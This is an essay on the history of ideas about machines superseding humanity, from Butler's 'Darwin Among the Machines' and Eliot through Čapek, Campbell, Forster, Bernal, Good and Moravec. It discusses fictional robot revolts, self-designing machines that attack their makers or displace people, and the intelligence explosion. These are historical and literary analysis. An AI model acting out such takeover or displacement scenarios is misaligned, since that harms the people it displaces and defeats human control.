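# Early Conceptions of Machine Superintelligence as a Successor to Humanity

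## What did it mean to call a machine humanity's successor?

The idea that machines will one day surpass human beings and take their place is older than the computer. Between 1863 and the end of the 1980s, scattered novelists, scientists and engineers, most of them British or American, argued for some version of it. Many presented it as the next step in evolution, with humans producing their own successors. They disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether being replaced would be bad.

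The modern word for such a machine is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific originality, wisdom and social ability. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had already defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good's definition is slightly stricter, but the difference doesn't matter here.

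"Successor" describes a machine's position rather than its ability. A successor takes over humanity's place as the dominant intelligence, whether people die out, live on under it or merge with it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of the early literature, retells two stories that show a machine can have either the position or the ability without the other. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory-made robots rise against their makers and take humanity's place, but they are not superintelligent. They depend on a written formula for producing more of their kind and cannot work it out for themselves. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a superintelligent machine that has been improving itself concludes that its care is ruining the people it looks after, and leaves the planet rather than take their place.

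### Four fates for the human race

At its bluntest, succession meant human extinction. In George Eliot's last published work (1879), a narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves while people weaken and finally disappear. The activity left on the planet is as intricate as human speech, but nobody is conscious of it. Taylor and Dorin describe the passage in *Chapter 3 Babbage Meets Darwin*, part of their book on self-reproducing machines.

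Under domestication, people survive as livestock or pets do. In an 1863 letter in *Canterbury Pieces*, Samuel Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to live rather comfortably. He expected machines to treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed, mend and breed them. Human comfort would therefore depend on the machines continuing to need that help.

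If humans and machines merge, they no longer compete. Two years after his letter, Butler took the opposite view and argued that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures. He saw them as extra limbs of the human body, and thought that the human and these limbs developed as one. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, went much further. He imagined a robot surgeon that models a conscious patient's brain in a computer, layer by layer. The patient tests each layer of the simulation against the living tissue, and the surgeon then cuts the tissue away. Moravec was motivated by disappointment at the thought of being upstaged by "our artificial progeny".

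In the remaining outcome, inheritance, humans give way to machines that count as their children. The last two humans in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) take comfort that the children of men still live. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the idea its best-known name. In the *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that the prospect of machines driving people out of existence alarmed him less than it did many others, because he regarded the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

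Inheritance by machines and human extinction can look the same from outside, since both can end with no people left, as Eliot's vision and Campbell's story do. The difference is whether the machines carry on anything of value, and for several writers that depended on whether the machines were conscious. Eliot's are not. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good considered a society of machines that outlives humanity without being conscious, called it a zombie world, and put its utility at zero. Moravec believed that machine awareness would grow into consciousness comparable with the human kind. A reader who is unsure whether it would cannot tell whether a forecast like Moravec's describes inheritance or extinction.

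People still use these labels inconsistently. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens at a Silicon Valley dinner where, as one guest paraphrased it, the host marvelled that his was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically. He proposed that people upload their own minds instead, which is merger rather than having children.

### Three things called evolution

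Natural selection is the spread of inherited traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce, without anyone choosing those traits. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave the clearest machine example in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself. The copies differ slightly by accident, and those that best suit their surroundings find fuel more easily and run longer, without an engineer selecting them. In a passage that *Chapter 3 Babbage Meets Darwin* reprints, Marshall pointed out that this is natural selection in full operation.

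In 1960 Fred Stahl, a mathematics student in Detroit, wrote a small artificial world for an IBM 650 computer. Programs crawled through a ring of 1,350 ten-digit words, "eating" the material they passed over and copying themselves, with occasional errors, once they had eaten enough. Taylor and Dorin's *Chapter 8 Afterword (2024)* describes the outcome. The first program produced a second, which ate its parent's next offspring and then took a lethal bite out of the parent. Although Stahl's world had reproduction, variation and competition, the only survivor was a mutant that could not reproduce.

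In artificial selection, people choose which individuals or designs to copy. In 1860 Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin, used boats to illustrate selection. Owners alter a rudder or a rig, people choose the better boats for each use, and over time one primitive boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while intermediate forms go extinct. Gray wrote that "this is natural selection", but by the definitions used here it is artificial, because sailors and boatbuilders do the choosing. Butler was more careful, and remarked in a footnote that human selection acts more quickly than nature's.

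Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, tools and customs that people pass on through learning rather than genes. Moravec plotted how much calculating power a dollar had bought since the start of the twentieth century and found that the cost of calculation fell about a thousandfold every twenty years, or by half roughly every two. Engineers built better calculators by studying earlier machines and each other's work, not through anything one calculator inherited from another. This process includes artificial selection, whenever buyers prefer one model to another, but it also includes teaching and deliberate invention, which have no real counterpart in breeding.

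Moravec's claim that culture moves faster than genes has defenders today, at least as a claim about people. The Nautilus article *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that cultural practices now spread faster than genes can and have become the main force in human evolution. Their argument does not imply that culture could do without people, but Good and Moravec both expected that it might once machines designed their own improved versions.

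### Four claims about speed

The question of how fast a writer expected all this to happen is ambiguous because it can refer to four quantities. The first is the arrival date, the year in which machines reach human level. The second is the pace of change in the years before that. The third is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which might last days or generations. The fourth is displacement, the time that machines already far ahead of people need to take their place.

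The early writers seldom separated how fast machines would advance from when they would match or surpass humans. Butler marvelled at the "gigantic strides" of machinery, yet expected humans to become inferior only in "the course of ages". In a 1951 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician Alan Turing thought thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, but he gave no date for their taking control, saying only that people should expect it "at some stage". Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow as machines designed better machines. These are separate predictions, and either could be wrong on its own. By 1998 Bostrom was treating the arrival of human-level AI and the speed of what follows as separate topics.

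When machines reach human level, how quickly they surpass it, and when they displace people are separate questions, as an invented case shows. Suppose two engineers, Ames and Brandt, write forecasts in 1960. Ames expects computers to improve slowly and reach human level only in 2160. She thinks the first machine to do so will redesign itself and be far beyond any person within a week, but will need another fifty years to displace anybody because it has no factories of its own. Brandt expects a human-level machine by 1980. He thinks each improvement after that will be difficult, so machines will pull far ahead only around 2080, after taking over most human work. A pollster who asked only for a date would class Ames as a sceptic, even though she predicts the more sudden takeoff.

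The twentieth century ended without the machine Good forecast, so his arrival date was wrong, but this doesn't settle whether a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion. The two questions are not fully independent, though. If machines begin helping to design their successors before they reach human level, the pace of progress before arrival becomes hard to separate from the speed of takeoff. Displacement can also start early. Eliot's narrator expects machines to take the jobs of less skilled people first and those of the most intellectual people later.

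### The record, 1863 to 1988

Most of the dates below come from Taylor and Dorin for the years before 1950 and from Muehlhauser for the years after.

- 1863: Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, tells the readers of a Christchurch newspaper that people are creating their own successors.
- 1879: Eliot imagines unconscious machines outliving humanity.
- 1920: Čapek publishes *R.U.R.*, which brings the word "robot" into English.
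- 1929: The crystallographer J. D. Bernal foresees people replacing their bodies, part by part, with machinery.
- 1932: Campbell's "The Last Evolution" makes machines the heirs of a dead human race.
- 1948–49: The mathematician John von Neumann argues that above a certain level of complexity, automata can build automata more complex than themselves.
- 1951: Turing predicts that thinking machines will soon outstrip people.
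- 1965: Good names the intelligence explosion.
- 1966: The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén publishes, under a pen name, a novel in which a self-reproducing computer takes over its own maintenance from humans.
- 1988: Moravec publishes *Mind Children*.

### Who wrote the history, and what they were looking for

Any such list reflects its compiler's interests. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, when he posted his timeline in March 2012. He wanted to record significant new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, up to 1993, and deliberately left out works that only argued that AI was possible or tried to predict its arrival. That rule is sensible for a history of danger, but it excludes much that belongs in a history of succession. The timeline omits arrival dates, which are half the material for comparing writers on speed.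 It also omits hopeful versions of the idea. Bernal has no entry, and Moravec appears as someone who thought humanity must rush towards a threat, with no mention of his "mind children". Because Muehlhauser wanted novel ideas, he left out repetitions too, so the timeline has no entries between 1863 and 1921 and doesn't show how common the thought was in those years.

The set also lacks sceptics. A reader complained beneath the post that the set was cherry-picked. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, the reader answered that nobody bothers to refute an idea until it becomes popular. The American author Wilford Hall, whom Taylor and Dorin discuss in *Chapter 3 Babbage Meets Darwin*, is at least one candidate. He wrote in 1891 that no inventor builds a machine and expects it to evolve inventions more complex than itself, which directly contradicts what von Neumann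 would later argue. Someone searching only for warnings would be unlikely to find it.

Muehlhauser's choices reappear in the short history on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where the timeline appeared. That history draws on the same series of posts and goes straight from Butler to Čapek. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) mentions Butler once, beside *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and begins its main account with Turing and Good. That emphasis is fair in a paper about preventing disaster from AI, but a newcomer could easily think that the whole idea arrived with the computer.

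Taylor and Dorin correct that impression, but their review is selective too. They looked for machines that both reproduce and evolve, which favours mechanical species over single brilliant minds, and they stopped in the 1950s. They acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and that the works they found, most of them written by young white men, may have a dystopian bias. Given this possible bias and Muehlhauser's interest in risk, a count of optimists and pessimists in the two histories would not mean much.

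Taylor and Dorin's *Chapter 8 Afterword (2024)* adds some works the survey missed, including Frigyes Karinthy's Hungarian novel *Voyage to Faremido* (1916). In it, Gulliver is stranded on a planet where machines build one another in a vast factory, four years before Čapek's robots did much the same. Alfvén's Swedish novel is another late addition. Language cannot fully explain these omissions, since an English edition of Karinthy's novel existed by 1978. Nor does it explain the omission of John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who proposed in English in 1833 that machines should make more machines, and who based his finances on a tenfold increase every year. Etzler wanted his machines to abolish work. He was writing a quarter of a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species* and had no thought of them evolving.

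Muehlhauser's timeline, compiled in 2012, also has no entry for the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote at length about machine intelligence in his *Summa Technologiae*. The book had no complete English translation until 2014, according to the blog essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*.

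## How did Victorian writers derive machine successors from Darwin?

Machines that made other machines impressed observers before Darwin published anything about species. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), which Taylor and Dorin quote, the narrator reflects on Manchester's factories and calls machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries". *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then explained how small inherited differences could build up into new kinds of creature without a designer. Over the next twenty years, Samuel Butler, Alfred Marshall and George Eliot each applied that explanation to machinery. They disagreed about who or what would do the selecting, which shaped much of how they imagined the future.

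Butler understood the theory he was borrowing. In December 1862 he published a dialogue in the *Press*, the Christchurch newspaper, that explained the theory with local examples. Settlers' cats multiply while quail are plentiful. When the quail run out, famine kills the weaker and slower cats, and the breed improves much as a flock of sheep does when the farmer culls it. Darwin came across the dialogue without knowing who Butler was. He sent it to an English editor because it gave "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory, though he had only a faint hope that it would be reprinted.

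### The letter of June 1863

Six months later, Butler began *Darwin Among the Machines* by comparing how fast machines and living things had advanced. He suggested that all machinery descends from the lever, and that the advance from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, made the progress of animals and plants look slow. In his account, plants had developed out of the mineral world, animals had followed plants, and now a "mechanical kingdom" had appeared, of which people had so far seen only the earliest prototypes.

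Engines don't starve or breed, so Butler replaced natural selection with selection by people, who keep and copy the machines that are useful to them and abandon the rest. Watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone came to use watches, clocks would die out as the early saurians had. He even found a vestigial organ in the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, the remains of a broad, flat foot that had once let a pipe stand on a table without scorching it. In a footnote, he explained that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection is quicker, though he thought natural selection surer, since people make mistakes and nature in the long run does not. This partly explains the difference in speed with which he began, because a pipe-maker can drop a useless part from the next pipe, while a useless organ dwindles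 only over many generations.

Butler then wrote that people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He didn't argue that this power could grow without limit, but he assumed it would keep growing. He concluded that in the course of ages machines would surpass people in strength, and also in self-control, since they would feel no greed, jealousy or remorse.

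Butler expected machines to keep people in comfort, as people keep horses and dogs, because the machines would need human help. He argued that if every human being died, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if they lost all their animals and could not trade abroad. This argument has a gap, because Butler wrote that people would always breed the machines, but a few lines later allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people had an interest in bringing that about.

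After promising his readers a comfortable servitude, Butler ends the letter by calling for war on the machines and urging that every machine of every sort be destroyed. If anyone thought this impossible, he added, that proved the servitude had already begun. The argument is clever, but it confuses dependence with subjection, since people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it.

### Limbs instead of rivals

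Butler had returned to London by the time the *Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work") on 29 July 1865. The essay describes machines as extra human limbs. Butler presented it as a vision brought on by hot whisky and water, but in the letter sent with the manuscript he admitted that he had written it deliberately, "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

Butler's argument starts from a difference between people and other animals. Chance and death shaped animal limbs over millions of years, without any forethought by the animals, but the ape that first carried a stick chose to add a limb. Carrying sticks led its descendants to walk upright. They found the stick useful as a weapon and a lever, and as they handled more things, their minds grew along with their bodies. Butler called the result a "vertebrate machinate mammal". Bees have only the limbs they are born with, so their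 way of life hardly changes from one century to the next. Butler counted even a railway train as a human limb, a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

Butler now credited people with the rapid progress he had credited to machines in 1863, and he described it in the same Darwinian terms. Natural selection, he wrote, had preserved the new limbs, and human society had absorbed them. Nothing in this account threatens to replace humanity, but people can now differ enormously in their equipment. He declared that the gap in physical organisation between rich and poor was far greater than any between races, and that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. Some of his evidence was plain Victorian prejudice, such as his claim that the Chinese had stopped inventing and that their civilisation had therefore become as fixed as that of ants.

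The dates suggest that Butler's essay on limbs was not a change of mind. On 1 July 1865, four weeks before it appeared, a London paper called the *Reasoner* printed "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter. According to a note in Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had written the essay on limbs before "The Mechanical Creation". He was developing both arguments at the same time, for readers on opposite sides of the world.

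### The treatise in *Erewhon*

Butler used both arguments in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator reaches a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines, and translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Much of the treatise answers objections that Butler had passed over or only touched on in 1863.

One objection is that machines are not conscious. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the Erewhonian writer replies that somebody ignorant of science, looking at the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. The writer then considers a plant that closes on flies but not on raindrops. If the plant has some consciousness, a steam engine may have a little too. If it has none, then conscious people descend from things without consciousness, and conscious machines might do the same. This shows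 that conscious machines are possible, but it gives no reason to think that steam engines are becoming conscious.

Another objection is that machines have no reproductive system. The continuation of the treatise, in *The Machines*, replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People might play the bee's role for machines. The treatise concedes that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble, but points out that a butterfly doesn't lay butterflies either. It also rejects the idea that a steam engine must have two parents, because a complicated machine is "a city or society". Specialised machines breed each of its parts, and a separate process puts the parts together. On this view, machine industry reproduces as a whole. Butler didn't address the harder question of whether this kind of copying would satisfy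 the conditions for natural selection.

The Erewhonian writer answers the common-sense objection that machines exist to serve people and vanish when they stop being useful. The writer accepts this but concludes that "they serve that they may rule". Animals improve by struggling with one another, and people do the struggling for machines, which cannot do it themselves. Anyone who fails to adopt better machines and scrap worse ones falls behind competitors who do, and suffers for it. The writer talks as if machines had schemes of their own, but the argument doesn't require them to want anything. Each mill owner buys a better loom for his own benefit, and together these purchases improve machines and make people more dependent on them. In the 1863 letter, Butler mentioned in passing that people had an interest in developing machines, but he did not explain why they would continue after being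 warned of the danger. The argument from competition explains why, and it is the best in any of his texts on machines.

"The Book of the Machines" argues that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge to make more, and that steam has let the population grow beyond what the country could feed without it. It therefore calls for destroying only the last three hundred years' improvements. After a long dispute over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians settle on 271 years.

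Butler reused the essay on limbs in the novel as the only serious reply to the treatise, but it fails to persuade the Erewhonians. Its Erewhonian author worries instead that machines may make people so equal in power that the physically weak survive and have children, until the human body shrinks to a vestige attached to its machines. H. G. Wells gave his Martians a similar anatomy in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where they are little more than brains that put on different mechanical bodies as they need them.

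### Five minutes and ten thousand years

Butler's statements about speed look contradictory because they depend on what he was comparing machines with. The Erewhonian writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and compared with that span he calls the more advanced machines creatures of "the last five minutes". He fears the rate at which machines are changing, which he says no class of beings has ever matched, rather than any existing machine.

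Yet the dates he gives are remote. He wonders how well organised the machines' reproductive system might be in twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand. In the last part of the treatise, in *The Machines*, people who are content to be ruled say that the revolution will hardly come in ten thousand years, "or ten times that", and that it will come so gradually that nobody's pride will suffer. Those two figures are a two-thousandth and a two-hundredth of the twenty million years that conscious life has existed. Even ten thousand years is about twice as long as writing has existed.

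These numbers need some care, because the ten thousand years comes from speakers who want to calm everyone down, although the writer who quotes them criticizes their complacency but doesn't dispute the figure. The wording is also from the 1901 edition, to which Butler added about sixty pages and tried to hide where he had added them. But the slow timetable fits Butler's account, in which people invent the next machine and decide which ones to keep at every stage. He never describes machines taking over their own design, so nothing in the argument would make the change speed up suddenly.

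### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* assumed the chapters on machines were making fun of Darwin. Butler denied it in the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated 9 June 1872. He said he had the deepest admiration for Darwin, and that the chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name.

Samuel Butler had been franker a month earlier, in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, where he called the idea that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. According to the editors' notes to the letter, that book drew an analogy between God's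 government in the Bible and the principles visible in nature, as part of an argument that God created both. Samuel Butler had not revealed his target because he thought the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear and the joke worked better without an explanation.

That is direct testimony from the author, and it is hard to set aside. But he had a motive for playing the idea down, since he was writing to a man he revered and whom critics had accused him of mocking. He also rewrote the piece twice in nine years, which is a little odd if it was mere fun, though people do revise their jokes. Taylor and Dorin take the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking because the novel grew out of his earlier articles. This seems too quick, because the essay on limbs was also one of those articles and also went into the novel, and he can hardly have believed both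 it and the rule of the machines. If he was serious about either, it was probably the essay on limbs. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901 he recalled that this essay had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still thought "quite sound", but he made no such claim for the rule of the machines.

So it isn't safe to count Butler among the people who expected machines to take over, although he did more than anyone before him to work out how they might. The argument from competition can be judged without knowing whether he meant it. His intent matters more for the comparisons with the clover, the butterfly and the knob on the pipe, because he told Darwin that exactly this kind of resemblance could make anything sound plausible. The novelist E. M. Forster admired Butler for mixing the actual with the impossible until readers couldn't tell them apart. Later readers,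 including Turing, who cited him in 1951, took from him what they wanted.

### Marshall's learning machine

In his Cambridge talk "Ye Machine" (c. 1867), the third in a series of four, Alfred Marshall asked in earnest how much of the mind a physical mechanism could account for. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes his machine as having sensors, moving parts and a brain made of wheels of many sizes. When two wheels happen to turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band, which tightens each time they do so again. Suppose one wheel turns when the machine senses heat and another when it pulls back its arm. The band slips at first, but after enough burns it grips, and heat alone makes the machine pull back its arm.

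Today this would be called associative learning. Marshall then added the ability to learn from good and bad results. He also added a second layer of circuitry, which he named the Cerebrum, so that the machine could run through a chain of future events before acting. He thought the machine could then progress to language, arithmetic, geometry and mechanics.

Marshall's machines could acquire instincts through natural selection among their varying copies, as well as through learning. Butler's machines evolve because customers choose between them, whereas Marshall's need no customers, which makes his account closer to Darwin's theory, though his reading on evolution was mainly in the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Marshall also thought selection could give machines the ability to cooperate, and even sympathy and moral character. Butler's Erewhonian writer, by contrast, doubted it would ever be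 safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

Marshall thought that such a machine might surpass its makers. With enough associations, it could discover laws that people had not, and dig for coal where nobody had heard of any. Taylor and Dorin's account of the talk includes no claim that the machine would replace humanity. Marshall could not have influenced other writers on the subject much, since his audience was a small club, though it included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, and the paper remained unpublished until 1994.

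### Eliot's argument with consolation

In George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the narrator, Theophrastus, argues with a friend called Trost, whose name is German for consolation. Trost is confident that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work. Theophrastus has been looking at real machines and is less optimistic. One is the Bank of England's coin-weigher, which checks in a fraction of a second whether a gold sovereign is up to weight. Another is a machine "for drawing the right conclusion", which *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) identifies as William Jevons's Logical Piano, a keyboard device that derived conclusions from a set of premises.

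Like Butler in 1865, Trost argues that machines are extensions of the human body, that they need people to build, feed and read them, and that "when we cease, they cease". Theophrastus replies that if better machines need less and less attention, as Trost has often maintained, the need might one day fall to nothing. He adds that every new invention has effects its inventor did not foresee, and that sooner or later, by design or by accident, there could be a machine that finds its own materials, repairs itself and reproduces by splitting or budding. After that, he says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

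Selection plays little part in this story, however. By the time the self-reproducing machines arrive, most people have already degenerated from having nothing to do, and the clever few have worn out their nerves trying to keep up with what the machines reveal. Theophrastus never explains what people and machines would be competing for. He also sets a much closer date than Butler does, suggesting that somebody able to see "a thousand years or so" ahead might picture a parliament of machines debating by electric discharge. He gives no calculation for the figure.

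He calls consciousness an "idle parasite", a useless accompaniment to work that molecules would do just as well without it. Eliot's partner, George Henry Lewes, had recently written on the scientific debate over whether animals are machines and whether feeling affects what bodies do. If feeling has no effect on behavior, natural selection does not favor it, and the silent planet at the end of the essay follows easily. A reader who thinks consciousness helps people act can reject that ending without denying that machines might reproduce.

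The literary scholar Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads Eliot's essay as a parody of both speakers and warns against treating the narrator's opinions as the author's. She finds that Theophrastus makes firm claims about what machine processes will do to people, though nobody knows anything about those processes. Trost is parodied too, for imagining that a brass button will free street-cleaners to contemplate the stars. On Small's reading, Eliot predicted how people would argue about intelligent machines more accurately than she predicted the machines themselves. The text supports her reading, since Theophrastus says "Nobody really holds them" when he disowns the ideas at the end.

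Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. The resemblance is close, but Taylor and Dorin point out that she could have reached the idea independently. She had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and Spencer was an old friend. Theophrastus, asked whose premises he is using, says only that they seem to be flying about in the air with other germs.

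## What did fiction and science add between 1900 and 1950?

The main idea writers added between 1900 and 1950 was that machines could design improved versions of themselves or their own successors. Samuel Butler's machines had improved only through people, and Alfred Marshall's had evolved through accidental variation.

Machines that design their own successors could improve faster and faster, because each better designer would carry out the next round of design. Natural selection has to wait for chance to supply a useful variation, and human inventors don't become cleverer each time they build a better loom. Machine evolution might still not speed up, since each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. I. J. Good turned the idea of accelerating self-improvement into an explicit argument in 1965. Earlier writers mostly just imagined it happening, and they disagreed about whether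 it would take ages or a night.

### Machines that design machines

Edmond Hamilton came close to the idea in "The Metal Giants," published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1926. A professor builds a conscious metal brain, which disappears from his laboratory. According to Glenn (2022), in *Radium Age AI*, a survey of machine stories from about 1900 to 1935, the brain then builds an army of robots 300 feet tall. Taylor and Dorin note in their *Afterword* that it deliberately keeps these robots too weak to revolt against it. The brain could apparently have built its equal, but it would then have faced the same risk of revolt as a human inventor.

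The British writer S. Fowler Wright published "Automata" in *Weird Tales* in September 1929. It is the earliest pulp story Taylor and Dorin found that centres on self-design. In the first of its three episodes, a distinguished scientist tells the British Association that machines will soon take over humanity's prerogatives. In the second, machines are everywhere and children are rare. In the third, one of the last people alive is drawing a picture, which machines cannot do because it takes imagination, and he faces execution for not finishing it properly.

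Wright's machines eventually need no human servicing and design their own offspring, but most of their advance comes earlier and by ordinary means. In the extracts that Glenn reprints, horses die out once there are steam ploughs and cars. Industrial workers then disappear because of economic pressure, and servants because fashion changes. Ships stop needing helmsmen, and soon afterwards cars stop needing chauffeurs. Some city populations rebel by continuing to have children, and the machines defeat them with the help of human allies. Wright was a fierce critic of birth control, so the childlessness in his story may owe as much to that view as to any theory about machines.

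Machines evolve slowly in "Automata", despite Wright's interest in accelerating technology. Taylor and Dorin describe the story as covering many eons of machine evolution. In a passage they quote in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of their book, Wright compares people in the early twentieth century to an ape that pulls branches together for shelter and could not have foreseen a cathedral.

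*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) describes a similar development that takes only a few days. The narrator is a machine called F-2. In 2538, people and thinking machines work together peacefully. The machines reason slowly and without error, while people guess before they have the evidence. Invaders then arrive from another star with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. In response, the machines spend a day building a new mind, F-1, that pools their knowledge. F-1 follows a hint about hydrogen from a human scientist, Roal, and builds F-2, burning out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing and takes it apart.

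The invaders kill everybody except Roal and one colleague, Trest. Roal is oddly cheerful and says that machines do not need thousands of years for each step of their evolution but leap ahead "overnight". F-2 works through the next night and produces a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home without destroying them.

Short summaries of the plot tend to leave out F-2's first attempt at this being. The new creature told F-2 that things made of matter were inefficient, and fired at it. F-2 survived by destroying the creature with a much stronger power plant that it still controlled. The second attempt turned out friendly, and Campbell doesn't explain why. A machine that builds its superior faces the same risk as people do, that its creation will attack it. Hamilton's metal brain had avoided this risk by building only inferiors.

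Self-design also does not accelerate on its own in Campbell's story. The machines had been thinking independently for decades before the invasion without making any such leap. They made it when they had an urgent reason, and they needed Roal's intuition to get started. Progress then seems to stop. F-2, writing some 125,000 years later, mentions no further advance on the beings of force, which it calls eternal and omniscient.

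Campbell's machines never attack humanity, and even try to shield the last two men from the alien invaders. But humanity was nearly extinct before the aliens came. The population had fallen from almost ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500, and most of those left had no useful work. Roal, himself human, calls humans parasites whom nature has now removed. Because of the aliens, the machines can succeed humanity without having destroyed it, but the invasion did not cause most of humanity's decline.

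### Revolt and the missing formula

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, the robots take over by force. They are biochemical workers without feelings. The factory's manager, Domin, says that making artificial workers is the same as making gasoline motors, which must not have tassels or ornaments. One of the factory's scientists then experiments with giving robots pain and irritability. They come to despise their masters and revolt, while human births collapse for unexplained reasons.

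The robots already do most of the work in the factory, but they still need the written formula to make more robots. The last human beings, besieged in the factory, believe the formula is in a safe and hope to trade it for their lives, but they find that it no longer exists. Without it, the robots who have conquered the world will die out as their bodies fail. The play's only hope is two robots who seem to have developed love and a human kind of reproduction, so the survival of the robot race depends on something closer to biology than to engineering.

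Čapek treated defeating people and continuing without them as separate abilities, and gave his robots only the first. Because the robots can follow a formula but cannot work one out, the secret of how to make them protects humans, or at least gives them something to bargain with. It would be useless against a machine like F-2, because once machines learn to design, they can do without the plans even if the plans stay secret. The robots take over quickly, within the working lives of the factory's managers, but they don't need to become any cleverer to do it.

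### Dependence without conquest

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, medicine, music and conversation. Their bodies have degenerated, much as Butler's Erewhonians had feared. Forster mentions that the Machine has developed new tubes and "nerve-centres", but it has no evident mind and no plans for people.

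In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, reprinted online by HILOBROW, people tend the Machine a little more efficiently and a little less intelligently every year. Each learns a portion of the instructions, and the better they know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'. Nobody alive understands the whole. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus", and civilisation ends when that breaks down. The slow decline and the sudden collapse have different causes. The Machine does not succeed humanity, because it fails along with the people who rely on it.

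In *Emperor of the If* (1926), which Glenn quotes, the British writer Guy Dent imagined war making people dependent on machines. Soldiers move into gas-proof machines to survive poison gas. A war to abolish the gas uses so much of it that civilians have to move into machines too, and in the next war the machines show their first signs of revolt.

Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) combined human dependence on machines with a machine that designs its own improvements. The machine leaves the human-like race that its care is ruining, on a planet called Dwranl, a near-anagram of Darwin. These people have lost their intelligence, their manners and their ability to look after themselves, and have begun to worship the machine. Taylor and Dorin attribute its departure to both the decline and the worship, since the machine concludes that people who treat it as a god are not dealing with it properly.

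Forster and Campbell both assume, without arguing for it, that comfort makes people helpless, and their plots follow from that assumption. Forster's point about divided knowledge is stronger because it does not require anyone to become stupid or lazy. A society of able specialists could still end up with no one who could rebuild the system that feeds them all.

### Bernal's mechanical man

The period's most detailed forecast was *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) by J. D. Bernal, a working scientist then about 28. He wanted to predict the future scientifically, by following present tendencies and setting aside his own wishes, though he asked readers to take the book's account of the human body as a fable. He considered the struggles with physical nature, the body, and human desires and fears separately, then combined them because developments in different fields affect one another.

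Bernal expected people to leave the planet by rocket and settle in hollow globes about ten miles across, each housing perhaps twenty or thirty thousand. A globe would live on sunlight and asteroid material and build new globes next to it, much as a single-celled animal divides. As the globes multiplied, they would diverge and compete for light and matter, and Bernal imagined a colony eventually leaving for another star. The globes are reproducing machines subject to something like natural selection, although people live inside them.

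The body was a harder problem. Bernal thought natural evolution far too slow to keep up with technology. Selective breeding might produce healthy people who lived to 120, but not a new kind of being. Altering heredity, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane favoured, would also be slow, and flesh and blood would limit the results. Bernal therefore proposed altering the body directly. Like Butler in 1865, Bernal counted tools as additions to the body, along with clothes and spectacles. He thought the decisive step would be to put such additions inside the living body. He also considered most of the existing body a waste, since a civilised worker's limbs consumed nine-tenths of the energy in food.

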